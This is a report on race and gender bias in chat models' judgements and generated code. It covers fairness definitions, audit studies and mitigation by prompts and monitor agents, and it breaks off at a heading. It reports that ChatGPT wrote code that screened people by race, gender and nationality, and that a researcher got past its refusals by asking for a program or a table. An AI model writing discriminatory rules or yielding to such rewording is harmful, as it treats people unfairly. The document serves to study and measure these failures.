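# Race and gender bias in chat models' judgements of quality, and what filters and prompts can do about it

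## What does it mean for a model's judgement to be biased by race or gender?

A chat model is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers written requests in ordinary language. People use these programs to judge other people and their work, for example by marking essays, picking applicants for interview or assessing employees. A judgement is biased by race or gender if it changes when only the person's race or gender changes. The bias can favour any group. It matters most where one system judges very many people, as already happens in recruitment. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, note that LinkedIn and Indeed, which process hundreds of millions of candidate profiles, have deployed AI screening.

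### How a chat model is made

A chat model is built on a large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, separates two stages of training. In the first, pre-training, the network predicts each next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, while the training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the error. The resulting "base model" can continue a document but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

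In post-training, developers first teach the network to answer requests by training it on example requests with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Human raters then compare answers and pick the better ones. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices, and reinforcement learning shifts the chat model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

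After training, the weights stay fixed, but the operator of a service can still shape the answers. A system prompt is text that the operator puts before the user's message. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, explains that ChatGPT received a general system message first, then anything the user had saved about themselves, then the request. For their hiring tests, Karvonen and Marks used a system prompt that told the model to act as a candidate screening agent. A content filter blocks, refuses or replaces a single request or answer because of its content. Developers can train the filter into the model, as a tendency to refuse, or run it as a separate program that checks text going in or out.

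### Four forms of judgement

A chat model's judgement can be a score, a ranking, a yes-or-no decision or a written assessment. A teacher might ask for a mark out of twenty, and a manager might paste in five CVs and ask for a ranking, strongest first. Users often ask for a decision, such as whether to interview an applicant. A head of department might ask for a paragraph on a colleague's year for a performance review.

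Bias is harder to detect in prose than in a number. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make matching next-word predictions for prompts that differed only in race or gender. The model then did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no bias tests, but in free text it kept inserting short remarks about the person's demographics, and its answers to the two versions of a prompt began alike and then diverged. An employer therefore can't assume that a model that does well on yes-or-no questions will also write even-handed references.

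### The definition, with an example

A model's judgement is biased by race or gender if the model judges the same work differently when the input signals a different race or gender. These signals, called demographic cues, include stated labels, names, pronouns, dialects and colleges.

Suppose a model scores two invented applications for a job as a laboratory technician. Both list the same chemistry degree and the same three years in a hospital lab, and they differ only in the applicant's name, which is Emily Baker on one and Lakisha Baker on the other. If the model consistently gives Emily 8 out of 10 and Lakisha 7, the name caused the difference. If it gives both of them 7 when any sensible employer would have given a 9, its judgement is bad but shows no bias in this comparison.

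A difference must be consistent to count as bias, because chat models' wording is partly random. Eloundou and colleagues sent ChatGPT the request "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of the two readings shifted with the user's stored first name, Ashley or Anthony. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", both names got the same mix. Testing for bias therefore requires comparing many answers from each group and using statistics to tell a real gap from noise.

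Demir and colleagues put this into symbols. A template T combines the content of a request, C, with a group, which gives two prompts, x = T(C, a) and x′ = T(C, a′). Let Y be the model's answer and H(Y) its substance: the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. An unbiased model satisfies

p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′) for every h.

Swapping "she" for "he" in a reference leaves H unchanged. Cooler praise changes it.

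Expecting the same answer regardless of race or gender only makes sense where neither affects what the right answer is. Some medical questions do depend on the patient's sex, and Demir and colleagues separated out such prompts before training a model to give equal answers. They concede that people could disagree about which prompts to separate. The decision is not hard for marking an essay or hiring a technician, because race and gender have no bearing on the quality of the essay or the technician's ability.

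The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a deeper objection, from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, that nobody can change a person's race or sex and keep everything else about them the same. Men are steered into mathematics and women away from it, so a mathematics degree is already partly a fact about sex. On this view, changing the name on a CV does not produce the same person with another gender. Weinberger replies that the causal interpretation still works if one studies the signals of race and sex. That reply seems good enough for testing chat models, but it means that a name swap measures only the response to a name. The name may also suggest social class. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) uses 500 names for each combination of race and gender to try to reduce this problem.

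### Three standards of fairness

The definition above requires equal treatment of identical cases. People who call a system unfair often have a different standard in mind, such as equal selection rates (the same share of each group gets through) or equal accuracy (the system is right about each group equally often). A system can meet one of these three standards and fail the others.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 50 in each group could do it. The employer asks for a licence, but fewer people in group B can afford the licence course. In group A, 50 people hold the licence, 45 of them capable. In group B, 25 hold it, 20 of them capable. A system that advances every licence holder, without considering group, treats identical files the same way. But it advances twice as many people from A as from B and misses 30 of the 50 capable people in B.

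Suppose the employer then also interviews 25 unlicensed applicants from group B, chosen at random from the remaining 75. Selection rates are now equal. But an unlicensed applicant from B has a one-in-three chance of an interview while one from A has none, so applicants with identical files are no longer treated the same. Accuracy for group B also gets slightly worse, since on average 15 of the 25 extra people cannot do the job.

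| Rule | Same file, same chance? | Advanced (A / B) | Capable people advanced (A / B) | Correct decisions (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence holders only | Yes | 50% / 25% | 90% / 40% | 90% / 65% |
| Licence holders, plus a draw for group B | No | 50% / 50% | 90% / 60% | 90% / 60% |
| Draw half of each group by lot | Yes | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |

The lottery in the last row passes on every standard and is useless to the employer.

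"Equal accuracy" can mean different things, as a dispute over the program COMPAS showed. American courts use COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and it does not take race as an input. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, a property called calibration.

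A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose a system gives every applicant a score of 0.8 or 0.2, and the scores match the actual rates in both groups, so that 80 per cent of high scorers and 20 per cent of low scorers are capable. In group A, 50 of 100 people get the high score, compared with 20 of 100 in group B. Group A then contains 50 capable people, 40 of them high scorers, while group B contains 32 capable people, 16 of them high scorers. An employer who interviews only the high scorers will meet 80 per cent of the capable people in group A and 50 per cent of those in group B.

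Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no scoring system can meet three fairness conditions at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups contain the same share of capable people. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that capable people have the same average score in both groups, and that incapable people also have the same average score in both groups. The same limit applies to approximate versions of the conditions.

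Equal treatment is also easy to confuse with equal selection rates, known as "demographic parity", and specialists have argued over how much the two differ. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) introduced a standard under which a prediction about a person must be the same as it would have been had they belonged to another group. Rosenblatt and Witter claimed in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) that any system meeting this standard also selects equal shares of each group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) argues that neither standard implies the other, even approximately. The 2017 paper had already shown that the link holds under particular assumptions about causes.

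Counterfactual fairness also requires more than passing a name swap, because changing a person's group can change anything about them that the group causes. In the licence example, a person from B might have been able to afford the course if they had belonged to A, so the licence rule could fail the counterfactual standard while passing every name swap.

Tests of chat models mostly use the swap, which compares two sets of applications that differ only in the race or gender they signal. Any difference in selection rates between the two sets (the callback gap) is therefore a breach of equal treatment. In a real pool of applicants, the same difference could come from differences in qualifications, such as licences, so the American four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates, doesn't test for equal treatment. Accuracy is even harder to test, because an employer rarely learns how the rejected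 applicants would have done.

### Where the bias could come from

The training text is the most obvious possible source of this bias. According to Türkoğlu, Bender and colleagues argue that web participation, data collection and filtering all favour views that are already dominant, so a model trained on the resulting text may repeat or amplify them.

The raters are another source of bias. About 40 people, mostly English speakers, labelled the data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and its developers said that this group did not represent everyone the model would affect. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) describes how prejudice among raters, or gaps in who gets asked, passes into the reward model and then, through reinforcement learning, into the chat model. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes.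 Demir and colleagues tested one reward model by having it score the same reply under two prompts that differed only in the person's race or gender. The reply scored higher when the person was white or male.

Developers also train models not to discriminate, and that correction could fall short or overshoot. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that the racial gap in hiring tests runs in opposite directions in older and newer models, which is hard to explain by the training text alone.

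Comparing base models with their post-trained versions ought to show which training stage is responsible for the bias, but so far the comparisons disagree. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten such pairs on hiring decisions and found that post-training enlarged a small advantage for female and Black candidates roughly fivefold. Bone and colleagues also compared ten pairs and found a shift of only 1.1 points towards women and 1.5 towards Black applicants. Outliers drove much of this shift. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 put Black applicants about 7 points behind, and post-training nearly eliminated that deficit. Without these two models, the racial shift is close to zero. Wang and colleagues stated race and gender outright, whereas Bone and colleagues signalled them with names, which may explain some of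 the difference in the size of the effects.

Reinforcement learning has a mixed record too. Eloundou and colleagues compared replies to users with male and female names from four OpenAI models before and after reinforcement learning, and found that harmful gender stereotypes were about 3 to 12 times less common afterwards. Demir and colleagues found that it widened the gaps. These results can both be true because the OpenAI models had stereotypes that training could reduce, while Demir and colleagues began with a model they had fine-tuned only on conversations that mention no people, so it had little bias at the start.

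In other tests, post-training had little effect on bias. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that it raised the expertise shown in answers but largely preserved the ranking of demographic groups. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on a test of whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to their counterparts (0.5 means no preference). The overall score was 0.591 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.594 at the last checkpoint. Because the first score was taken after fine-tuning, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning.

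Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tracked gender bias through the training of OLMo 3, whose makers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They asked each version for stories about workers of unstated gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning and 3.1 times after the last stage. Some of the first increase may be due to wording, since the base model needed a different prompt, but the prompt stayed the same for the later increase. The study measured assumptions about gender rather than judgements of quality. The fine-tuning examples are evidence against the simplest explanation of the shift, that the model copied them, because they contained only 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones and linked most of the occupations with men.

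## Do chat models still write race and gender into decision rules?

A chat model can judge people one by one, or it can write a program that judges them. If the program contains a rule about race or gender, it applies that rule to everyone it processes. Anyone who can read code can see the rule, so programs are a good place to look for bias. In tests, models released up to 2025 still wrote such rules, usually more often for gender than for race. Some instructions that name the attributes to leave out greatly reduced the problem.

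### The December 2022 tests

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 4 December, Steven Piantadosi, who heads a computation and language lab at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a Twitter thread of answers it had given him. He had asked it for Python programs, including a function to check whether someone would be a good scientist, given their race and gender.

Press accounts of the result differ. Alba (2022), in *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails*, wrote that the code accepted only white or Asian men. The Daily Beast's *OpenAI’s Impressive New Chatbot Isn’t Immune to Racism* (2022) and The Story Exchange reported that it accepted only white men. Piantadosi told The Daily Beast that ChatGPT's answers varied between attempts, which may explain the difference. In another answer, a child's life was not worth saving if the child was an African American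 male. The Intercept's *The Internet’s New Favorite AI Proposes Torturing Iranians and Surveilling Mosques* (2022) described a program for deciding whether to torture someone. It returned yes for people from North Korea, Syria or Iran.

Sam Biddle, the Intercept reporter, then tried similar requests, including one for code to identify air travellers who posed a security risk. ChatGPT wrote a scoring system that added points for being Syrian, Iraqi, Afghan or North Korean, or for having visited those countries. In its invented examples, John Smith, an American who had been to Syria and Iraq, scored 3, and Ali Mohammad, a Syrian, scored 4. Biddle's tests concerned nationality and religion, not race and gender, but they showed that ChatGPT's refusals were unreliable. It sometimes declined to write the traveller program because it would be discriminatory, then wrote it when Biddle repeated the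 request.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to Piantadosi's thread by suggesting that he give the answer a "thumbs down", the button users press to send feedback. Piantadosi told Alba that this left users to fix the problem, when the company should be examining the model's design, training data and goals. OpenAI did not answer requests for comment from The Daily Beast or The Story Exchange. Its website already warned that ChatGPT might occasionally produce biased content despite its safeguards.

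By the time of Alba's report, OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's answer to the scientist request, and it now said that it was "not appropriate" to decide such a thing by race or gender. That was a better answer, but blocking one request can leave the underlying tendency in place. Piantadosi had got round the existing safeguards by asking for a program or a table instead of an opinion.

### How much those tests prove

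Piantadosi showed that ChatGPT could write a racist and sexist rule, but not how often it did so. He was looking for requests that would expose bias, and he posted a handful of answers. He gave no count of the attempts that produced harmless code, so his examples don't provide a rate to compare with other models or later versions.

Later tests of GPT-4 show that a single answer can miss bias that appears when the same request is repeated. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave five models 334 requests for functions about income, employment and health insurance. On a single run, GPT-4 wrote code that treated people differently by gender for 38.92 per cent of the requests. Over five runs, it did so at least once for 74.55 per cent of them, but all five times for only 9.58 per cent. If every request had been equally likely to produce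 bias, the last figure would have been below 1 per cent, so some requests must have produced it much more reliably than others.

The scientist request was also loaded, because it gave race and gender as the only inputs, and a programmer given two inputs will normally use them. But ChatGPT could still have answered acceptably by declining, as it later did, or by writing a function that returned the same answer for everyone. The wording doesn't explain the direction of the bias either, since the request didn't specify that white men should pass.

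Some early research had a similar weakness. Huang and colleagues criticise a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues that asked models to complete functions with names such as "find_disgusting_people". The completed functions are objectionable, but few employers would ask for them. A more useful test makes a neutral request, supplies relevant information alongside race and gender, and repeats the request enough times to estimate how often the model uses race or gender.

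### A controlled test

*Bias Unveiled* (Ling, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this kind, and *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) extended the work. Their SocialBias-Bench contains 343 programming tasks on topics such as university admission, staff benefits, licences and suitable occupations. A program called Solar turns each task into a request, sends it to a model and tests the code that comes back.

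The request contains a class, which is a code template that lists a person's attributes and the values each can take. Some attributes are relevant to the decision, and others are sensitive, such as race, gender and religion. The model has to write the missing function without being told which attributes to use.

One task asks for a function that selects people suitable to be journalists. The relevant attributes are the person's degree subject (journalism or communication) and communication skills (high or very high). In the example that Rabbi and colleagues give, the model wrote a function that accepts anyone who studied journalism and is not transgender. Solar then creates people who differ only in gender and compares the answers:

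| Degree subject | Gender | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Journalism | Female | Yes |
| Journalism | Male | Yes |
| Journalism | Transgender | No |
| Communication | Female, male or transgender | No |

The function fails because the third answer differs from the first two. It rejects all communication graduates, so testing only them would have missed the bias. Solar therefore tests every combination of values. The function also wrongly ignores communication skills.

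In symbols, let f be the function, n the person's other attributes, and p and p′ two values of one sensitive attribute. The function is biased if f(n, p) ≠ f(n, p′) for some n. This is the same idea as swapping the name on a CV, except that here the swap tests the program and not the model that wrote it. The Code Bias Score is the percentage of biased programs among those that run:

Code Bias Score = 100 × (biased programs ÷ programs that run)

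Rabbi and colleagues collected 1,715 programs from each of four models, five per task. GPT-3.5 had the highest overall score, 60.58 per cent, which Ling and colleagues had published first. But the overall score counts a difference on any of seven attributes, including age, education and employment status. The scores for gender and race alone are much lower.

| Model | Any of seven attributes | Gender | Race |
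|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.58% | 20.93% | 19.42% |
| Codechat-bison (Google) | 40.06% | 14.69% | 10.44% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.33% | 5.25% | 4.31% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28.34% | 10.90% | 7.81% |

One program in five is still a serious rate, given that the tasks supplied relevant information and did not ask for a rule about race. The favoured race varied by model, which the 2022 example would not suggest. When programs used race, those from GPT-3.5 most often favoured Black people, those from Codechat-bison white people, those from CodeLlama Asian people, and those from Claude Hispanic and Asian people.

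The scores also depend heavily on a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.2 raised CodeLlama's overall score from 28.50 to 65.19 per cent and reduced codechat-bison's from 40.06 to 19.36. A ranking of models at one temperature may therefore not hold at another. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the models people use now.

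### Newer models and less visible rules

Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o (a 2024 model) and a version of Google's Gemini. They had each model write 100 functions per task, then ran them on real records with one attribute changed. They counted a function as biased if the change altered the result for more than 10 per cent of the people. This threshold is lenient, so some people's results may have changed even where the score is zero.

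Much of the sex bias in GPT-4o's functions for assessing credit risk came from the instruction to use every attribute supplied. Under that instruction, 62 per cent of the functions were biased by sex. When GPT-4o could choose which attributes were essential, 21 per cent still were, compared with 32 per cent for Gemini.

The rates were higher for functions predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, where 78 per cent of GPT-4o's functions were biased by sex and none by race. This is weaker evidence of a prejudiced judgement, because the task is to predict income and sex does help to predict it. The difference between sex and race is more informative, because the model used sex but not race, even though race could also help with the prediction.

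GPT-4o's avoidance of race depended on how the request was worded, though. In a third task, predicting reoffending from the COMPAS records, only 7 per cent of its functions were biased by race. When Chen and colleagues changed the request so that the model first listed the attributes it thought necessary and then saw the attributes on file, the figure rose to 80 per cent. The new request mentioned race only in the list of available attributes, which the earlier request had also contained.

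Code can also use race or gender without an explicit rule. Much decision-making software learns its rules from past records, and the programmer chooses only which attributes it may learn from. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, compared the two kinds of program across ten models, the newest being GPT-5 Mini, from 2025. They asked for code to predict things like creditworthiness, employee performance and exam success. Models used a given sensitive attribute in about 59 per cent of programs with explicit rules and about 88 per cent of programs that learn from data.

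The models were selective about which attributes they included. Bui and colleagues added three useless attributes to each task: an ID number, a favourite colour and a favourite prime number. In code that learns from data, Llama 3.3 70B kept 89.1 per cent of the sensitive attributes but only 11.0 per cent of the useless ones. Qwen2.5 Coder 32B showed no significant use of race when it wrote explicit rules about income, but it included race in 94 per cent of the programs that learn from data, so checking only the explicit rules would have missed this.

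Including race in this way creates a risk of discrimination but doesn't guarantee it, because the finished program may give race no weight, depending on the records it learns from. Bui and colleagues counted only whether the attribute was included, so their 88 per cent is not comparable with the Solar scores, which count only cases where the output changes.

Their results also help to explain the 2022 answer. Llama 3.3 70B used sensitive attributes in 90 per cent of its explicit rules when it was offered only five non-sensitive ones, and in 20 per cent when it was offered 90. Piantadosi's request offered no non-sensitive attributes. In programs that learn from data, the extra attributes made almost no difference (95 and 93 per cent).

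None of these studies includes a frontier model from 2026, so they leave open whether the strongest current models write the same rules.

### Does reasoning first make the code fairer?

Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Older models can do something similar when told to think step by step. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the code fairer.

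Rabbi and colleagues found that telling their four models to think step by step and consider the condition carefully to ensure fairness often made bias worse. GPT-3.5's overall bias score rose from 60.58 to 72.65 per cent, and codechat-bison's rose from 40.06 to 55.51. CodeLlama's fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. The result for Claude 3 Haiku is doubtful because all eight of its bias figures match those the paper gives elsewhere for Claude's ordinary prompt, which looks like a copying error.

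The researchers then added a persona, telling each model that it was a fair and impartial developer. Three of the four models scored worse with both instructions than with neither. Claude's rate of gender bias rose from 5.25 to 16.24 per cent, and its rate of racial bias rose from 4.31 to 14.51 per cent.

*How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. The study tested nine open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on code for hiring, college admission and medical treatment. Reasoning reduced the average share of biased programs from 0.64 to 0.40. It also reduced average code quality from 0.72 to 0.59, as measured by PyLint, a tool that checks for errors and poor style.

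Four of the nine models (CodeLlama 7B, Llama 2 13B, DeepSeek-Coder 7B and Qwen3-32B) accounted for about 87 per cent of the total fall in bias. The share of their programs that were biased fell from about 0.7 to 0.2, but their code quality halved, from 0.71 to 0.36. In the other five models, the share of biased programs fell only from 0.61 to 0.56, and code quality rose slightly.

Sun and colleagues measured bias without running the programs. Their checker looked for conditions that raise or lower a person's score because of a sensitive attribute, and it counted a program with none as unbiased. A program that is cut short or garbled has fewer conditions of any kind, so it is more likely to pass. Solar, by contrast, leaves out programs that won't run. A model that began to write broken code could therefore look fairer in Sun and colleagues' results but not in Solar's.

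Sun and colleagues suggest instead that quality fell because the models reasoned more about demographic attributes and fairness and less about the code. Both explanations could be partly right. Measuring bias only among programs that work would help to separate them.

The instructions also differed, with Sun and colleagues saying only "Let's think step-by-step!" and Rabbi and colleagues also mentioning fairness. A vague appeal to fairness could lead a model to bring race and gender into a rule that would otherwise have ignored them. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a model assessing applicants to a teaching course reasoned that it should avoid disadvantaging any group, then wrote code that gave an extra point to applicants who were male or from a minority. That would count as bias in both studies, whatever reasoning the model gave.

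More specific instructions have worked better. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to work out which attributes were necessary and which to avoid. On the income task, this cut the share of functions biased by sex from 78 to 5 per cent, but the share biased by age fell only from 99 to 89 per cent. When they told the model which attribute was protected before it chose its inputs, measured bias fell to zero for every attribute in all three tasks. Sun and colleagues tried an earlier prompt by Huang and colleagues, which lists the protected attributes and asks for step-by-step thinking. Across five models that were already reasoning, it reduced the share of biased programs from 0.56 to 0.19, with a moderate loss of quality (0.77 to 0.69). For Qwen3-14B, the share fell from 0.59 to 0.10 with no loss of quality.

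Reasoning alone therefore seems to do little to reduce bias in models that still write sound code. Telling them which attributes to avoid seems to do more, though it isn't guaranteed to work. In 2023, GPT-4's overall rate of biased code fell only from 59.88 to 36.23 per cent when Huang and colleagues listed the protected attributes and told it not to write biased code. Bui and colleagues found that a general instruction to avoid bias didn't work. An explicit ban on sensitive attributes, combined with step-by-step thinking, narrowed the gap between the two kinds of program but did not close it. Whether similar instructions work when the model itself judges job applicants is a separate question.

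### Repairing the code

Because code can be run, developers can also test it and send it back for correction. In 2023, Huang and colleagues ran each function on people who differed in one attribute, gave GPT-4 a report of any differences in the results and asked it to fix them. The best version of this method cut the share of biased functions from 59.88 to 4.79 per cent.

Ling and colleagues did the same with Solar and GPT-3.5. The overall score fell from 60.58 per cent to 29.15 after one round of feedback and 8.77 after three. By then, racial bias had disappeared and gender bias was 0.35 per cent. Both improvements are large, but the same tests that guided the repairs also produced the final scores. A developer would need a suitable set of tests for each new program, and the scores don't measure faults that the tests don't cover.

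Rabbi and colleagues therefore tried to find bias without running any tests. They first divided the work between several copies of GPT-3.5, with one writing the requirements, one designing the program, one writing the code and one testing it. This lowered the overall score to 24.49 per cent, from 35.95 when the copy writing the code worked alone in the same system. Telling every copy to consider fairness raised the score to 31.06. They produced only one program per task in each arrangement, so some of that rise may be due to chance.

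In the paper's own method, the Fairness Monitor Agent, one copy of the model reads the task and lists the attributes that the decision requires. Every other attribute is off limits. A second copy writes the code, and other copies check it against the list and rewrite it if necessary, for up to three rounds. The overall bias score fell from 48.40 to 16.91 per cent over the three rounds. Gender bias fell from 4.08 to 0.58 per cent and racial bias from 2.92 to 0.29 per cent. The code also made better use of the relevant attributes.

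Most of the remaining bias concerned employment status, where it fell only from 22.16 to 16.62 per cent. Rabbi and colleagues think the checker tended to accept employment status as relevant because it is closely connected with income, which is also why the developer had used it. If so, using one model to check its own work is limited, since the checker may share the developer's assumptions. They tested the method only on GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026.

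Sun and colleagues intervene earlier, at the reasoning stage. Their system, ProbeDebias, adds a sentence to the model's chain of thought stating that the reasoning contains bias. It then uses a small add-on, trained on labelled examples, to measure the probability the model assigns to that sentence. If the probability is high, the system treats the reasoning as biased, and a larger model, Qwen3-Max, rewrites it without the bias. The original model then writes its code from the new version.

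On the hiring, admission and medical tasks, ProbeDebias reduced the share of biased programs from 0.56 to 0.09 across five models, with almost no change in code quality. Part of the benefit came from shortening the reasoning. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, summarizing the reasoning, with no instruction to remove bias, cut the share from 0.58 to 0.30.

The method worked much less well on unfamiliar tasks. When Sun and colleagues applied it, without retraining, to 32 tasks from the Solar benchmark, the share of biased programs fell only from 60.0 to 54.4 per cent. With 320 programs in each condition, a difference that small could be due to chance. A company that buys such a tool because of its original results could be disappointed if its own tasks differ from those in the original tests.

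Even a successful repair may leave a rule that doesn't mention race but excludes many more Black applicants than white ones, such as one that rejects people from certain postcodes. Solar would pass such a rule, just as a name-swap test passes the licence rule.

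## How is bias in a judgement measured?

Researchers usually measure bias with a paired test, such as the name swap, repeated many times. Social scientists have tested employers and landlords this way for at least fifty years, and their results provide a human baseline to compare chat models with.

### Fictitious résumés

Hiring records alone can't show whether employers discriminate, because employers see things about applicants that the records leave out. Some researchers therefore sent pairs of actors, one white and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for the same jobs. But no two actors are exactly alike, and the actors knew the purpose of the study, which could have affected how they behaved.

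Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), avoided both problems by sending résumés instead of people. They answered about 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually with two stronger and two weaker résumés. They chose one résumé of each kind at random to get a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and gave the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington.

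Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. The gap was 2.3 points for weaker résumés and 4.1 for stronger ones, so a test that used only weak résumés would have understated it.

Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), ran a much larger version, with 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 big companies. The companies contacted 25.1 per cent of applicants with white names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, which copies their design for chat models, gives the human gap as 1.6 points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants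 lost.

Men and women did equally well on average, but companies differed widely, with some favouring men and others women. A chat model could likewise favour, for example, women for nursing jobs and men for building jobs. An average gap of zero would not reveal this, so testers need to look at different kinds of job separately.

### Testing a chat model instead of an employer

A chat model is easier to test than an employer. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, so the field experiments used different résumés and random assignment to even out the differences. With a model, researchers can submit each application in a fresh conversation that contains no trace of the other, so they can change the name and leave every other word alone.

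In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues showed why this is worth doing even when real applications are available. They had GPT-3.5 rate 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district on a scale from 1 to 5. If an employer had advanced only those with a 5, Black and Hispanic applicants would have done better than white ones. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants would have done better, and with a cut-off of 3 there would have been almost no difference.

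These estimates were imprecise, and the groups may have differed in their qualifications, so they could not show whether the model was biased. Gaebler and colleagues then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. Any consistent difference in how the model judged the versions had to come from the names, pronouns and other cues they changed. Some researchers also compare each version with a blinded copy, which has no demographic cues.

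### Counting the pairs that differ

In a hypothetical example, a model screens 1,000 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair are identical except that one has a white name and the other a Black name.

| | Black-named version advanced | Black-named version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **White-named version advanced** | 500 | 60 |
| **White-named version rejected** | 40 | 400 |

The model advances 560 of the white-named applications and 540 of the Black-named ones, so the callback gap is 2 points. The 900 pairs that got the same decision contribute nothing to this gap. It comes entirely from the other 100. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named version advanced (60), c the number in which only the Black-named version did (40), and n the total number of pairs:

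callback gap = 100 × (b − c) ÷ n

A split of 60 to 40 could also happen by chance. If the model had no bias, each of the 100 pairs would be like the toss of a fair coin, and 100 tosses rarely give exactly 50 heads. McNemar's test measures how surprising the split is:

statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here the statistic is 19² ÷ 100 = 3.61, just short of 3.84, the threshold above which researchers conventionally call a result "significant". An unbiased model would exceed 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time.

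With ten times as many pairs and the same rates, b is 600 and c is 400. The gap is still 2 points, but the statistic is 199² ÷ 1,000 = 39.6, which is far too high to be explained by chance. A small test that finds no significant gap is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair. A very large test can make even a trivial gap significant, so the size of the gap has to be judged separately.

Whether a result is significant also depends on which version of the test is used. The formula subtracts 1 to correct for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. Without this correction, the statistic for the 1,000 pairs would be 4.00, and the same result would be significant. Statisticians disagree about which version to use. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour a variant called the mid-p test, which would also make this result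 significant, with a probability of about 4.6 per cent.

The evidence from real employers was much clearer. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, 111 employers favoured the white applicants and 46 favoured the Black ones, which gives a statistic of 26.1. About 88 per cent of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly because they called nobody back.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. If a tester uses the same job advertisement for several pairs, a quirk of that advertisement can affect all of them, and the test will overstate the evidence. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used four pairs per advertisement, so it also reports calculations that treat each advertisement as a single unit.

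### Ratings, ranks and odds

A small bias may not show up in yes-or-no decisions. A model might advance both versions of a strong application but rate one higher. Testers who use ratings compare the two groups' averages, and often divide the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much the ratings vary, so they can compare tests that use different scales. By convention, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations counts as small.

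Ranking candidates is closer to how an employer chooses among many applicants for one job. Bias is usually measured as the difference in average position between groups. But one candidate can rise only if another falls or ties, and the order in which the tester lists the candidates can affect the result.

Some researchers measure the log-odds of "yes", which are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability that the model answers "yes". Some services reveal the probability that the model assigned to each possible next token, so a tester can detect a shift in p from, say, 90 to 85 per cent, even though the model would most likely answer "yes" both times.

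Log-odds make differences near 0 or 100 per cent look larger. A fall from 98 to 96 per cent changes the log-odds by 0.71, while a fall from 50 to 48 per cent changes them by only 0.08. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, the log-odds of contact were 0.115 lower for Black names, so the odds were about 11 per cent lower. The callback gap shows more clearly how many people lose an interview, but log-odds are more useful for finding a weak influence that has not yet changed any decisions.

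### What names signal

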